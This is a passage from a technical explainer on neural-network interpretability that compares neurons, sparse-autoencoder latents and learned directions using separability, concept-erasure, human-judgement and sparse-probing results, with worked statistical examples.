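| Named entities, 7 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.70 |

Every SAE scored higher than the ordinary units on every dataset. Between SAEs of the same size, the sparser one always scored higher. However, there are reasons to doubt the size of the gap.

The score has a special rule that sets D to 1 when all of a unit's activations belong to a single concept. This can raise the scores of SAE latents, which are inactive on most inputs, but not those of ordinary units, which are active on every input. The effect on an individual score can be large. Suppose a unit perfectly separates one of the 14 DBpedia classes but has the same activation distribution for the other 13. The formula gives it 0.31, below the average for Gemma's ordinary units. If the unit is instead inactive on the other 13, the rule gives it 1. A sparser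 SAE probably has more latents that qualify, and latents active on only a few inputs can also look separable by chance. Some of the advantage of sparsity may therefore come from how the score treats inactive units.

The ordinary units were also residual-stream coordinates, which have no activation function, so the comparison doesn't contradict what Arora and colleagues found for MLP neurons.

Labels may also limit the score. The news dataset gives each story one topic, even when the story clearly has two. In the preprint of the same title, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) examined six sentences that fit two topics, among them a business story about Microsoft and Dell winning a software contract from the US Air Force. In three units that separated the topics well, the activations stayed within the range of the main topic but shifted towards the second. The researchers interpret the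 shift as polysemanticity. It could equally be a correct response to a story about both business and technology. With only one label per story, the score counts that response as overlap.

### Does higher separability help to erase a concept?

Fereidouni and colleagues then tried to remove one concept from the model's predictions without damaging the others. They changed the activations after the final transformer block and calculated a score, where higher is better, by taking the fall in accuracy on the target concept minus the average fall on the other concepts. They also measured perplexity, which rises when a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text.

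Their own method, APP, estimates the probability π that an activation came from the target concept and multiplies the activation by 1 − π. If π is 0.75, a quarter of the activation remains. APP doesn't change activations that lie more than 2.5 standard deviations from the concept's mean, where the estimate is unreliable. AURA, an older method, reduces each unit's activation by a fixed factor based on the unit's AUROC. Full masking sets the units most active for a concept to zero.

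| Dataset | Gemma, ordinary units | Gemma, 65k SAE with 93 active | DeepSeek, ordinary units | DeepSeek SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| News | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| Emotions | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| DBpedia | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| Named entities | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.57 |

The table gives the accuracy results for APP. There were 40 comparisons between SAE latents and ordinary units, covering four Gemma SAEs, five datasets and two measures (accuracy and confidence). APP worked better on the SAE latents in 38 of them, AURA in all 40, and full masking in only 19. For parts of speech, full masking of the SAE latents reduced accuracy on the target and on the other concepts by exactly the same amount, so it wasn't selective.

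On DeepSeek, APP erased concepts better when applied to SAE latents than to ordinary units, but it also raised perplexity more, by 1.3 to 7.1 compared with 0.03 to 0.27. On Gemma, applying APP to the SAE in the table raised perplexity less than applying it to ordinary units on four of the five datasets.

Across all models and datasets, the separability score correlated at 0.77 with how selectively the partial methods, such as APP and AURA, erased a concept, and at 0.66 for full masking. Fereidouni and colleagues conclude that separability reliably predicts precise erasure. But much of the correlation could come from the difference between ordinary units and SAEs, which differ in many ways besides separability. Comparing SAEs of the same size is a better test, and the prediction fails in that comparison. The sparser SAE had higher separability in all ten pairs, but with APP the less sparse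 one erased more selectively in seven. The erasure results mostly come from single runs, though repeats on some datasets gave the same ranking of methods. I would trust the score to show that SAE latents differ from residual-stream coordinates, but not to choose between two SAEs.

### A minimum set of numbers

A few measures together cover ranking, false alarms and close relatives, though no single measure covers all three. The right-hand column uses the French direction from the example above, with the natural mixture of negatives.

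| What to report | French example |
|---|---|
| Frequency of the concept in natural data | 1% |
| AUROC against the natural mixture of negatives | 0.994 |
| AUROC against the closest relative | 0.64 (Spanish) |
| Threshold, and how it was chosen | 3, fixed before testing |
| Recall at that threshold | 84% |
| Precision at that threshold and natural frequency | 49% |
| Number of test inputs in each group | For example, 500 French, 500 Spanish, 500 German and 50,000 English |

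Readers can use the group sizes to judge how uncertain the other figures are. With 500 French texts, a recall of 84 per cent has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, but with 50 it would be about 5. The test set can include extra Spanish and German texts as long as the researcher restores the natural proportions when computing precision and the overall AUROC. If no threshold is needed, average precision computed at the natural proportions can replace precision and recall.

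## Judging a direction by its strongest inputs

Selectivity measures require labels, but a direction found by an SAE or a clustering method has none. The usual substitute is to rank a large set of inputs by activation and look for what the top few share. If the ten highest-ranked sentences are all French, "French" is a sensible first guess at what the virtual neuron detects.

### Scoring how alike the top inputs are

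Inspecting images by hand is slow and subjective. Klindt and colleagues therefore defined an interpretability index, the average similarity between pairs of a unit's top M images:

II(w) = Σ_{j≠k} sim(x_j, x_k) / (M(M − 1))

They used M = 5. Their printed formula divides by M alone and includes each image's similarity to itself, which changes the scale but not the ranking of units. They tried three versions of sim: closeness in average colour, a perceptual measure called LPIPS that compares the two images' features inside a trained image classifier, and a label match that is 1 if the images share a class and 0 otherwise. With the label match, a unit whose top five images are three dogs and two cats scores 0.4, because four of the ten pairs match.

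The index ignores everything below the top five. The monosemanticity score, from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), uses every image and weights each pair by the unit's activations:

MS = Σ_{n≠m} ã_n ã_m s_nm / Σ_{n≠m} ã_n ã_m, with ã_n = (a_n − min a) / (max a − min a)

Here s_nm is the cosine similarity between images n and m, measured with a separate image encoder such as DINOv2. The version above divides by the total weight, which fits the paper's description of a weighted average and its reported scores of up to 1.00. The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead.

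To compare the score with human judgement, the researchers showed people the top 16 images for each of two units and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. They asked 1,000 such questions, chosen so that the score differences were evenly spread, and the majority answer agreed with the score 79 per cent of the time. Agreement was close to chance when the scores differed by less than 0.1, and above 90 per cent for the largest differences.

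The score has a weakness that matters for virtual neurons. It rescales each unit's activations so that the lowest is zero. If a typical image is still well above zero, nearly every pair of images counts, and the score ends up near the average similarity of two random images. This happens with the original units of the vision model CLIP, which averaged 0.0135 with a standard deviation of only 0.0003. SAE latents averaged between 0.03 and 0.23, but the gap is weaker evidence in their favor than it looks, because the original units could hardly have scored differently.

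A good concept direction would have the same problem. In the earlier example, the concept appears in 1 per cent of inputs, and the average projection is 4 with the concept and 0 without it. Suppose the dataset has 50,000 images, and that two images with the concept have a similarity of 0.8 and all other pairs 0.0135. The lowest projection is about −4.2, so an average image without the concept gets about half the weight of an average image with it, and images without the concept are 99 times as common. The score is 0.0138, although the direction's AUROC is 0.998. Subtracting 3 from the projections and applying a ReLU raises the score to about 0.75. A raw projection therefore needs an offset and a ReLU before anyone compares its monosemanticity score with that of an SAE latent.

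Very sparse units have the opposite problem, because a latent that is active on just two near-identical photographs scores close to 1. In the widest SAEs, the best latents reached 1.00 and the worst fell to about −0.1. Latents active on only a few images may explain both extremes, so it helps to report how many images activate the unit.

### An early comparison on a small image network

Klindt and colleagues first checked their similarity measure against human data from *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), for which Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel collected more than 130,000 responses to a task. A participant sees nine images that strongly activate a neuron and nine that barely activate it, then picks which of two new images also activates it strongly. Klindt and colleagues automated the task by choosing the new image that was most similar to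 any of the nine strongly activating images.

The automated choices predicted the human ones with an AUC of up to 0.71 in the early layers of ResNet50, an image classifier, and less well in later layers. Klindt and colleagues therefore used only an early layer, in a ResNet50 trained on the small images of CIFAR-10. An AUC of 0.71 is modest agreement, and the human data covered only single neurons, not other directions.

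The researchers compared the layer's 256 neurons with directions from PCA, ICA, NMF, sparse autoencoders and K-means clustering, which used each cluster's centre as a direction. K-means had the best mean index, at −0.0159, against −0.0188 for the best sparse autoencoder, in arbitrary units where higher is better. The number of clusters (128, 256 or 512) made no difference. K-means also improved on the neurons when given only the half of the layer with the lowest index.

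K-means probably has a built-in advantage. A cluster's centre lies among images with similar activation vectors, so its top images are likely to be close neighbours, which raises their score on the index. The gap between neurons and directions is also weak evidence that the network learned those directions, because Klindt and colleagues found that clusters already beat neurons in a network with random weights. Training did change what the top images had in common, from low-level properties such as colour towards class labels.

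Adding neurons together doesn't by itself produce coherent top images. Klindt and colleagues added the standardised activations of every pair of neurons in a layer, and a large fraction of the sums had a lower index than the better neuron of the pair. A good fraction had a higher index, mostly when neither neuron's index was high to begin with.

Sparsity would be a convenient substitute for these measures because it needs neither labels nor image comparisons, but Zimmermann and colleagues found no meaningful relation between how sparse a unit's activations were and how well people understood the unit. Klindt and colleagues report a link, but they measured sparsity by how close together a unit's top images lay on a map of image similarity, which is nearly the same as the index.

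### Experiments with human judges

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024; revised March 2026) is the largest direct comparison of neurons and learned directions using human judges. It presents three online experiments with 481 participants and 16,835 responses, using the two-choice task above. Each participant saw only neurons or only learned directions. The experiments covered 80 neurons each from ResNet50 and VGG16, spread over many layers, and one matching direction for each neuron.

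Colin and colleagues derived the directions using non-negative matrix factorisation, without concept labels. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most, split the layer's activations on those images into ten components, and kept the component that was most often the strongest. Each direction is therefore a cleaner version of part of what one neuron responds to. The experiment doesn't test directions derived from labels, such as a difference of means or a fitted classifier, which might do better or worse. The test images also included the 300 used for fitting, which may have slightly favoured the directions.

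Like earlier studies, the first experiment had a flaw that let participants answer correctly without knowing what the neuron responded to. In one trial, the weakly activating images were of monkeys, so a participant could answer by ruling out the monkey image. For the later experiments, the researchers chose weakly activating images from the same ImageNet classes as the top images, or from broader categories when they couldn't find enough.

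| Network | Matched classes | Neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | No | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50 | Yes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Yes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The figures are the percentage of correct choices, where guessing would give 50 per cent, and their 95 per cent confidence intervals are about ±1.5 points. People did better with the directions in every comparison, and on ResNet50 the gap grew from 4.7 to 8.9 points once the easy semantic cue was controlled for. After reviewing the trials, Colin and colleagues think this control worked only partly, but the advantage is still real, though moderate. People also matched the neurons' images correctly about three times in four, so the neurons were far from meaningless.

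Colin and colleagues also report that directions' advantage over neurons grows in deeper layers. For directions, accuracy correlated with depth at 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For neurons, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. But a significant correlation in one group and not in the other doesn't show that the two correlations differ. If we treat the groups as independent, the correlations differ by about 1.7 standard errors in ResNet50 and 1.0 in VGG16. The trend is plausible, but 80 units per network are too few to confirm it.

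ResNet50 and VGG16 looked about equally easy to understand when the units were neurons, but ResNet50 was ahead by 3.6 points when they were directions. Colin and colleagues explain this by axis alignment, which they measured with the Hoyer index of each direction's weights. The average was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. In a layer of 512 neurons, that corresponds to equal weights on about 195 and 166 neurons, so directions in both networks are spread widely, slightly more so in ResNet50.

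The lower figure shows only that the directions are less aligned with the neurons. They read it as a sign of more superposition, but the three-neuron layer has no superposition and its French direction still has a Hoyer index of 0.09. Because alignment can differ in this way, comparing two networks by their neurons alone can be misleading.

Newer studies use vision transformers and harder tasks. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), 377 participants gave 13,400 responses about SAE latents from six models. They had to predict where in a new image a latent would be active, or describe what it represents. The models ranked similarly on both tasks. Large general-purpose models such as DINOv2 and CLIP were consistently harder to interpret than supervised models of the same size, and interpretability didn't correlate with performance on any benchmark the researchers examined.

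### The interpretability illusion

Top inputs depend on both the unit and the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the top sentences for neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. On questions from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, its top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In novels, the top sentences described characters pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who used only one of these datasets would have given the neuron a clear and confident label.

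To see how common this was, two people looked at sets of ten sentences from four datasets and judged whether each set had a pattern.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets judged | Both judges saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences of a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences of a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. In the second row, the top sentences for a direction with random weights had patterns as clear as those for a real neuron. A clear pattern in a virtual neuron's top sentences is therefore little evidence that its direction is special.

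Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to geometry. BERT places similar sentences near each other, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and to share a topic. Each dataset occupies its own region of the space, so the furthest sentences come from a different neighbourhood in each dataset. The same mechanism could favour cluster centres in image networks, and the comparisons by Klindt and Colin each used only one dataset per network. Some patterns also come from the judges, one of whom found 0.56 patterns per direction while another found 1.6.

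BERT may still have meaningful directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues split the sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether each word became steadily more or less frequent from the lowest group to the highest. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23 to 30 per cent of combinations of word and neuron, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. Only 1.9 per cent passed in all four datasets, but chance would produce almost none. Most often the words were common ones such as "can" and "is", which are easy to overlook in a list of ten striking sentences.

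A label based on a direction's top inputs deserves some trust if it also holds on a different dataset and if the concept becomes steadily more common as the activation rises. Both checks take little extra work.

### Looking below the top

Even on one dataset, the top inputs are a tiny and unusual part of what a unit responds to. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) found that the highest activations account for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect. It also found that inputs with lower activations are often very different from the top ones and can't be reliably predicted from them.

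An example makes the finding less surprising. Suppose a unit is active on 10 per cent of inputs, with an activation of 10 on the top 0.1 per cent of all inputs and an average of 2 on the rest of its active inputs. If its effect is proportional to its activation, the top inputs produce only about 5 per cent of its total effect.

Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts and testing the description by how well it predicts the neuron's activations on new images. A simpler remedy is to sample inputs from the whole range of activations. According to Colin and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues did this when one of them rated 162 neurons and SAE latents, and the latents were still much easier to interpret. Klindt and colleagues instead drew all the images in their automated task from the middle of the activation range. Accuracy fell for both neurons and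 directions but remained higher for directions.

Such sampling can reveal, for example, that the "French" direction from the previous section responds almost as strongly to Spanish. The table uses the same mixed collection, in which 1 per cent of the texts are French.

| Projection | Share of all texts | French | Spanish | German or English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 6 | 0.03% | 79% | 21% | almost 0% |
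| 5 to 6 | 0.2% | 69% | 31% | 0.05% |
| 4 to 5 | 0.6% | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| 3 to 4 | 0.9% | 38% | 43% | 19% |
| 2 to 3 | 2.7% | 5% | 9% | 86% |

Someone who reads only the top five texts will probably see four or five French ones and call this a French neuron. Someone who reads twenty texts from each band would instead conclude that it responds to Romance languages, and would see that the signal has mostly disappeared below 3. The bands need equal samples because a random sample of all the texts would contain almost nothing from the top bands. Any overall figure should then weight each band by its share of the texts.

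Sampling by activation can still fail to separate things that often occur together. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) describe a neuron that responds to cartons but gets labeled "cat" because cats often sit in cartons. For each top image, they find the most similar image on which the neuron's activation is below its average, such as a cat without a carton. They show both sets to a vision-language model and ask what the top images contain that the others lack. The resulting labels were more specific and more accurate than labels from top images alone.

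A label obtained in any of these ways is a hypothesis, which the measures from the previous section can test. Bouanani and colleagues use an image generator to make new images from the label, then compute the AUROC of the neuron's activation on these images against random ones. A neuron that responds to cartons but is labeled "cat" should score badly, because most generated pictures of cats contain no carton.

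## Comparing a direction with the neurons it combines

A direction with an AUROC of 0.998 may combine hundreds of neurons, or nearly all of its score may come from one. In the second case, the researcher could have used that neuron instead. To tell the two cases apart, a reader should ask for scores on the same held-out inputs for the direction, the best single neuron, the best k neurons for several values of k, and all the neurons in the layer.

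The three-neuron layer shows why the middle values of k matter.

| Neurons used | AUROC for French |
|---|---|
| Neuron 3 alone, sign reversed | 0.69 |
| Neuron 1 or neuron 2 alone | 0.875 |
| Neurons 1 and 2, added together | 1 |
| French direction, all three neurons | 1 |

The French direction gives every neuron some weight, but two neurons are enough to detect French. Their activations sum to at most 4 for English sentences and at least 6 for French ones. Adding neuron 3 only removes the variation within each language, which matters for measuring a concept's strength but not for detecting it.

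### Sparse probing

Sparse probing is the standard way to find the best k neurons. A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier with at most k non-zero weights. Earlier researchers scored neurons one at a time and kept the top k. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee et al.) refined this into a search for good combinations and applied it to more than 100 concepts in seven language models. The procedure has six steps.

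1. Label the inputs and record each neuron's activation, averaging over tokens if the label describes a whole text.
2. Keep the neurons whose average activation differs most between positives and negatives, and discard the rest.
3. Choose k of the remaining neurons.
4. Fit a new classifier on those k neurons alone.
5. Score it on held-out inputs.
6. Repeat for other values of k and for other layers.

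The third step is the hardest because a layer of 8,000 neurons contains about 85 billion sets of three. For small k, Gurnee and colleagues used an algorithm that provably finds the best set among the neurons left after step 2. For larger k, they fitted a classifier, then repeatedly dropped the neurons with the smallest weights and refitted it, going from 256 neurons down to one. Refitting matters because removing neurons usually changes the best weights for the rest.

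The second step saves time but can discard useful neurons. In the two-neuron layer with activations (t + d, d), it would discard neuron 2 because that neuron's average is the same with and without the concept, even though subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 removes the noise d. If a probe on all neurons beats every sparse probe, this filter is one possible reason.

### Reading the curve

Plotting the score against k shows how widely a concept is spread. Suppose several neurons carry a concept, each with its own independent, normally distributed noise. The best combination of k of them then has

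d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂² + … + d′ₖ²)

where d′ᵢ is the d′ of neuron i alone. The table compares three layers in which the full direction has a d′ of 4.

| Where the concept is | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 40 | k = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron with d′ = 4 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Four neurons with d′ = 2 each | 0.92 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 400 neurons with d′ = 0.2 each | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.998 |

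The direction's own AUROC is 0.998 in every row, so it can't distinguish the three layers. They differ in the shape of the curve, which is flat from the start when one neuron carries the concept, levels off early when a few do, and rises slowly when the concept is spread over many.

In the early layers of the Pythia language models, Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to compound words such as "social security". Many single neurons that seemed to detect one compound word almost perfectly also responded to many unrelated phrases in a wider sample of text. Adding the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other phrase observed. In the middle layers, by contrast, some single neurons tracked a whole context, such as French text or code in the programming language Go.

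A curve that rises with k doesn't prove superposition. A model might have one neuron for each sport, so that detecting athletes in general takes several neurons even though each is easy to label. A researcher can check whether only one of these neurons is active for each athlete. This check doesn't work for a concept such as "living female soccer player", which may combine separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing soccer.

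A flat curve can also be misleading, because a sparse probe needs only one neuron (k = 1) even if ten carry the same information. To find the others, the researcher has to remove the chosen neuron and run the search again.

### Why a large weight need not mean a large contribution

It is tempting to skip the probes and look for the neurons with the largest weights in w. But a neuron with a large weight may hardly vary. A better measure of its contribution to the projection is

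cᵢ = wᵢ × sᵢ

where sᵢ is the standard deviation of neuron i's activations over the inputs.

| Neuron | Weight | Standard deviation | Contribution | Share of variance if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2% |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 30% |
| C | −0.5 | 6 | −3 | 68% |

Neuron A has by far the largest weight but the smallest contribution. The Hoyer index is 0.63 for the weights and only 0.30 for the contributions, so the weights make the direction look much more axis-aligned than it is. The sparse-probing method that drops the smallest weights has the same problem unless the researcher first puts the neurons on a common scale.

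Correlations complicate matters further. The variance of the projection is

Σᵢ cᵢ² + Σ_{i≠j} cᵢcⱼρᵢⱼ

where ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between neurons i and j. If B and C have a correlation of 0.9 and A is independent of both, most of B's contribution cancels against C's. The standard deviation of the whole projection is then about 1.6, which is less than B or C contributes alone. Holding C at its average would raise it to about 2.1. In such a case the contributions describe the sum correctly, but no neuron's share makes sense on its own.

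A neuron's contribution to the spread also differs from its contribution to detecting the concept. Multiplying wᵢ by the difference between neuron i's average activations on inputs with and without the concept gives the neuron's part of the gap between the two groups of inputs. In the two-neuron layer, neuron 2's part is zero, although detection gets much worse without it. The safest test of a neuron's importance to a direction is therefore to remove the neuron, refit the weights and measure how far the held-out score falls.

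### Small circuits of neurons

Arora and colleagues rank neurons by a similar product, but they replace the weight with the neuron's effect on the model's output. Their main task was subject-verb agreement, in which Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". For each neuron, they multiply the difference between its activations on "The parents" and "The parent" by the gradient of the model's preference for the correct verb. They keep the highest-scoring neurons, which are called a circuit, hold all others at their average activations, and measure how much of the preference remains.

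An MLP layer computes its neuron activations, then multiplies them by output weights to get the vector it adds to the residual stream. Earlier circuit studies had treated the coordinates of that output vector as neurons. Using the activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller for the same quality. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the activation function gives the activations a privileged basis, which the output vector lacks.

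SAE latents still gave somewhat smaller circuits under Integrated Gradients, a standard scoring method that averages gradients over several steps. The gap closed with RelP, a newer method that replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations before taking the gradient. With RelP, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost completely, and removing them almost eliminated it. Neuron circuits were also competitive with SAE circuits in two Gemma 2 models.

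This is strong evidence against assuming that neurons are a poor basis, but it concerns only one kind of sparsity. Arora and colleagues counted the units needed for one narrow grammatical task, counting a neuron separately at each token position. Their result doesn't show that any single neuron detects plural subjects. They also say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

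### A vote among coordinates

The claim that a trained direction adds almost nothing comes from *Bag of Dims* (Nalagatla, 2026), which is mostly about coordinates of the residual stream. Nalagatla ran each token in the vocabulary through a model as the only input and recorded just the sign of each coordinate. For each of 175 categories, such as animals or countries, Nalagatla used 50 example tokens to find which coordinates had a typical sign. A new token's score is the share of those coordinates on which it has the typical sign.

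| Reading method, Qwen 3.5-4B | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best single coordinate | 0.80 |
| Vote of the selected coordinates | 0.981 |
| Trained linear probe | 0.9997 |

The often-quoted gain of 0.018 is the difference between the last two rows. The best single coordinate scores far below both. In a check of 15 categories at this layer, an average of 65 of the 2,560 coordinates passed the usual selection threshold, so the vote combines many units, with a weight of +1 or −1 on each sign. Its success shows that simple weights work well, but it is little evidence for reading coordinates one at a time. The single-coordinate score may be too low, because it uses only the sign of each activation, not its size.

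When a category is rare, an AUROC gain of 0.018 could improve precision a great deal. With a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens, an AUROC of 0.981 means that an average of roughly 4,600 other tokens rank above each category token, compared with about 75 at 0.9997. Some of those tokens may belong to the category without being among its 50 examples. In running text, the vote's average AUROC fell to 0.81.

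Nalagatla calls the probe's weights "axis-aligned" because 99.9 per cent of the weights checked had the same sign as their coordinate's own relation to the category. The probe's weight could still be spread over many coordinates, so this isn't axis alignment in the earlier sense. The check also covered only coordinates with an AUROC above 0.7, so it left out any that help only by cancelling noise, like neuron 2 in the two-neuron layer.

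The paper's comparison with SAEs shows that k should match, because the result depends on how many units each side uses. On Gemma 3 4B, a vote of about 200 coordinates averaged 0.952, well above the 0.824 average of the single SAE latent most active on the examples, but slightly below the 0.958 of a classifier on 20 latents.

### Features built from groups of neurons

Small groups of neurons are a middle ground between single neurons and directions that span a whole layer. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, look for such groups without labels. They apply a version of non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to MLP activations. It requires each feature's strengths to be non-negative but allows negative weights on the neurons, which suits neurons with negative activations. During fitting, they keep only each feature's largest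 weights and set the others to zero.

To test detection, they had a language model describe each feature and write sentences that did or didn't fit the description. They scored the sentences by the cosine similarity between the feature and the activation vector. More than three-quarters of the features responded more to fitting sentences. The features did about as well as public SAEs, and better than SAEs trained on the same data with the same number of latents. The features also beat SAEs at pushing the model's text towards a concept, and often matched or beat the difference of means.

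In GPT-2 Large, for example, the features for the seven days of the week shared a core of neurons, and each day also had some neurons of its own. Amplifying the shared neurons raised the model's scores for all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying Thursday's own neurons raised the score for "Thursday" by 4.5 and changed the scores for the other days by between −1.7 and +0.6.

This suggests that the number of neurons a concept needs depends on the negative examples. The core neurons would probably account for most of the separation between "Thursday" and ordinary text, but they would do little to separate "Thursday" from "Wednesday" because they respond to both. A curve of score against k should therefore be reported with the negatives used, just as an AUROC should.

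The groups are sparse partly because the method forces them to be, so their size isn't an independent measurement. Shafran and colleagues tested fewer than 500 features at a time. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, systematic large-scale comparisons with SAEs remain limited.

### What happens as models grow

The best single neuron may improve with scale even if the typical neuron doesn't. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied neurons that recur in independently trained models, which they call Rosetta Neurons. To find them, they ran the same inputs through two models and kept pairs of neurons that were each other's closest match by correlation. In language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion, the number of Rosetta Neurons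 grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons therefore has only about three to five times as many Rosetta Neurons, so they make up a smaller share of the total.

Rosetta Neurons also differed more from other neurons in larger models. In Pythia, their vocabulary kurtosis rose with model size, while that of the other neurons stayed near zero. In vision models, a language model judged from each neuron's top images whether it had a single meaning. As scale increased, more Rosetta Neurons and fewer of the other neurons were judged to have one. Both measures are proxies, and the second has the weaknesses of any judgement based on top inputs.

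Dravid and colleagues explain the split with an isolation score s. For each feature, take the neuron most aligned with it. Then s compares the variance that comes from the feature with the variance from everything else mixed into the neuron:

s = variance from the feature / variance from other features

If a concept is present in half of the inputs and the interference is normally distributed, then d′ = 2√s, so an isolation score of 1 corresponds to a single-neuron AUROC of 0.92.

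Their theory treats a network with N neurons as having a limited budget for isolation. It maximises

Σ wᵣ log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σ sᵣ ≤ κN

where κ is a constant and wᵣ, the importance of the feature with rank r, falls as r^(−β) with β above 1. The logarithm means that cleaning up an already clean feature brings little benefit. The solution is

sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features ranked above the cutoff r₀, and 0 for the rest

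and the cutoff grows as N^(1/β). Suppose β is 5/3 and the cutoff is at rank 1,000. Feature 500 then has an isolation score of 2.2, and feature 2,000 has 0. With ten times as many neurons, the cutoff moves to about 4,000 and the two scores rise to about 31 and 2.2. Clean features get cleaner and some new ones join them, but a long tail stays mixed. These scores come from the theory, which assumes superposition, and aren't measurements of a real network.

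Dravid and colleagues used a single Rosetta Neuron from Pythia 6.9B to pick JavaScript functions out of code in several languages, with an F1 score of 0.98. Another neuron that was also active on JavaScript text scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for random selection. A fitted JavaScript direction could improve greatly on the second neuron but hardly at all on the first.

### How the findings fit together

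Most of the disagreement comes from counting different things.

| Work | Units | What "few" or "sparse" refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | MLP neurons | Units needed to carry out one task |
| Nalagatla | Mainly residual-stream coordinates | No sparsity claim: simple weights on many coordinates |
| Shafran and colleagues | Groups of MLP neurons | Neurons with non-zero weight in one feature |
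| Dravid and colleagues | MLP neurons | Share of neurons that recur across models |

A large model could have a small but growing set of very clean neurons and a much larger mixed population. Some tasks might need only a few hundred neurons from both populations, and many categories might still be easy to read by combining dozens of coordinates. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* is consistent with this. Larger models represented concepts more sparsely on average, but some concepts, such as parts of speech, hardly changed, and others may have split into finer concepts with their own neurons.

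Studies conflict on whether the residual stream's coordinates are special. Nalagatla found them about as readable as MLP neurons, with single-unit averages of 0.80 and 0.82 in Qwen 3.5-4B. This is hard to reconcile with the hundredfold advantage that Arora and colleagues found for MLP activations over MLP outputs, and with the low separability of residual coordinates that Fereidouni and colleagues measured. The difference between reading a category and carrying out a task may explain part of the conflict, because a vote can easily pool many weak signals.

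The second conflict is over superposition, which the scaling theory assumes and Nalagatla doubts. Nalagatla's main evidence is that the signs of any two coordinates have very little mutual information, 0.0014 bits on average in Qwen. For two balanced signs, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.04. But weak correlations can add up. If 900 coordinates all had that correlation in the direction of the vote, the variance of the vote would be about 40 times what it would be if they were independent. Nalagatla also found that a nonlinear probe did no better than a linear one, but this only shows that a direction is enough to read these categories, and that direction may still need to combine many coordinates.

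Equal sparsity wouldn't make neurons and directions equally easy to understand, as Colin and colleagues showed for image networks in a comparison using human participants. A more direct test would plot held-out score against k for MLP neurons, residual coordinates and SAE latents together, using the same concepts, layer and negative examples for all three.

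## Ruling out scores that arise by chance

Comparing a supervised direction's score with a neuron's is not quite fair, because a researcher fits the direction to labels and then uses labels to score it, whereas the neuron exists before anyone collects labels. The direction can therefore score higher even if the activations contain no information about the concept.

### Fitting a direction to noise

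Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and a researcher labels 500 inputs. To reproduce the labels exactly, the weights must solve 500 equations of the form

w·a(x) = t

with 1,000 unknowns. A solution exists for almost any labelling, including one made by flipping coins. It fails only if some activation vectors are weighted sums of others. A perfect training score therefore means nothing here, and extra data help slowly. With about 2,000 inputs, roughly half of all possible labellings are still perfectly separable.

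The difference of means is less flexible, but it overfits too. If the neurons contain only independent normal noise and half of the inputs have each label, its d′ on the training data is about

2√(number of neurons / number of inputs)

For 1,000 neurons and 500 inputs this is 2.8, which gives a training AUROC of 0.98. On new inputs the AUROC is 0.5. Even with 50,000 inputs, the training AUROC would be 0.58. Real neurons are correlated, which usually makes the inflation smaller, but measuring how much remains requires held-out inputs.

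### Picking the best neuron is also a search

A single neuron has no fitted weights, but picking the best of 1,000 neurons still uses the labels. If all the neurons are independent noise, the best one reaches an AUROC of about 0.58 on 500 balanced inputs and about 0.77 on 50. Chance scores can also be high in a large dataset if the concept is rare. With 10 positives among 10,000 inputs, the best noise neuron scores nearly 0.8. On held-out inputs, the neurons picked in these examples would average 0.5.

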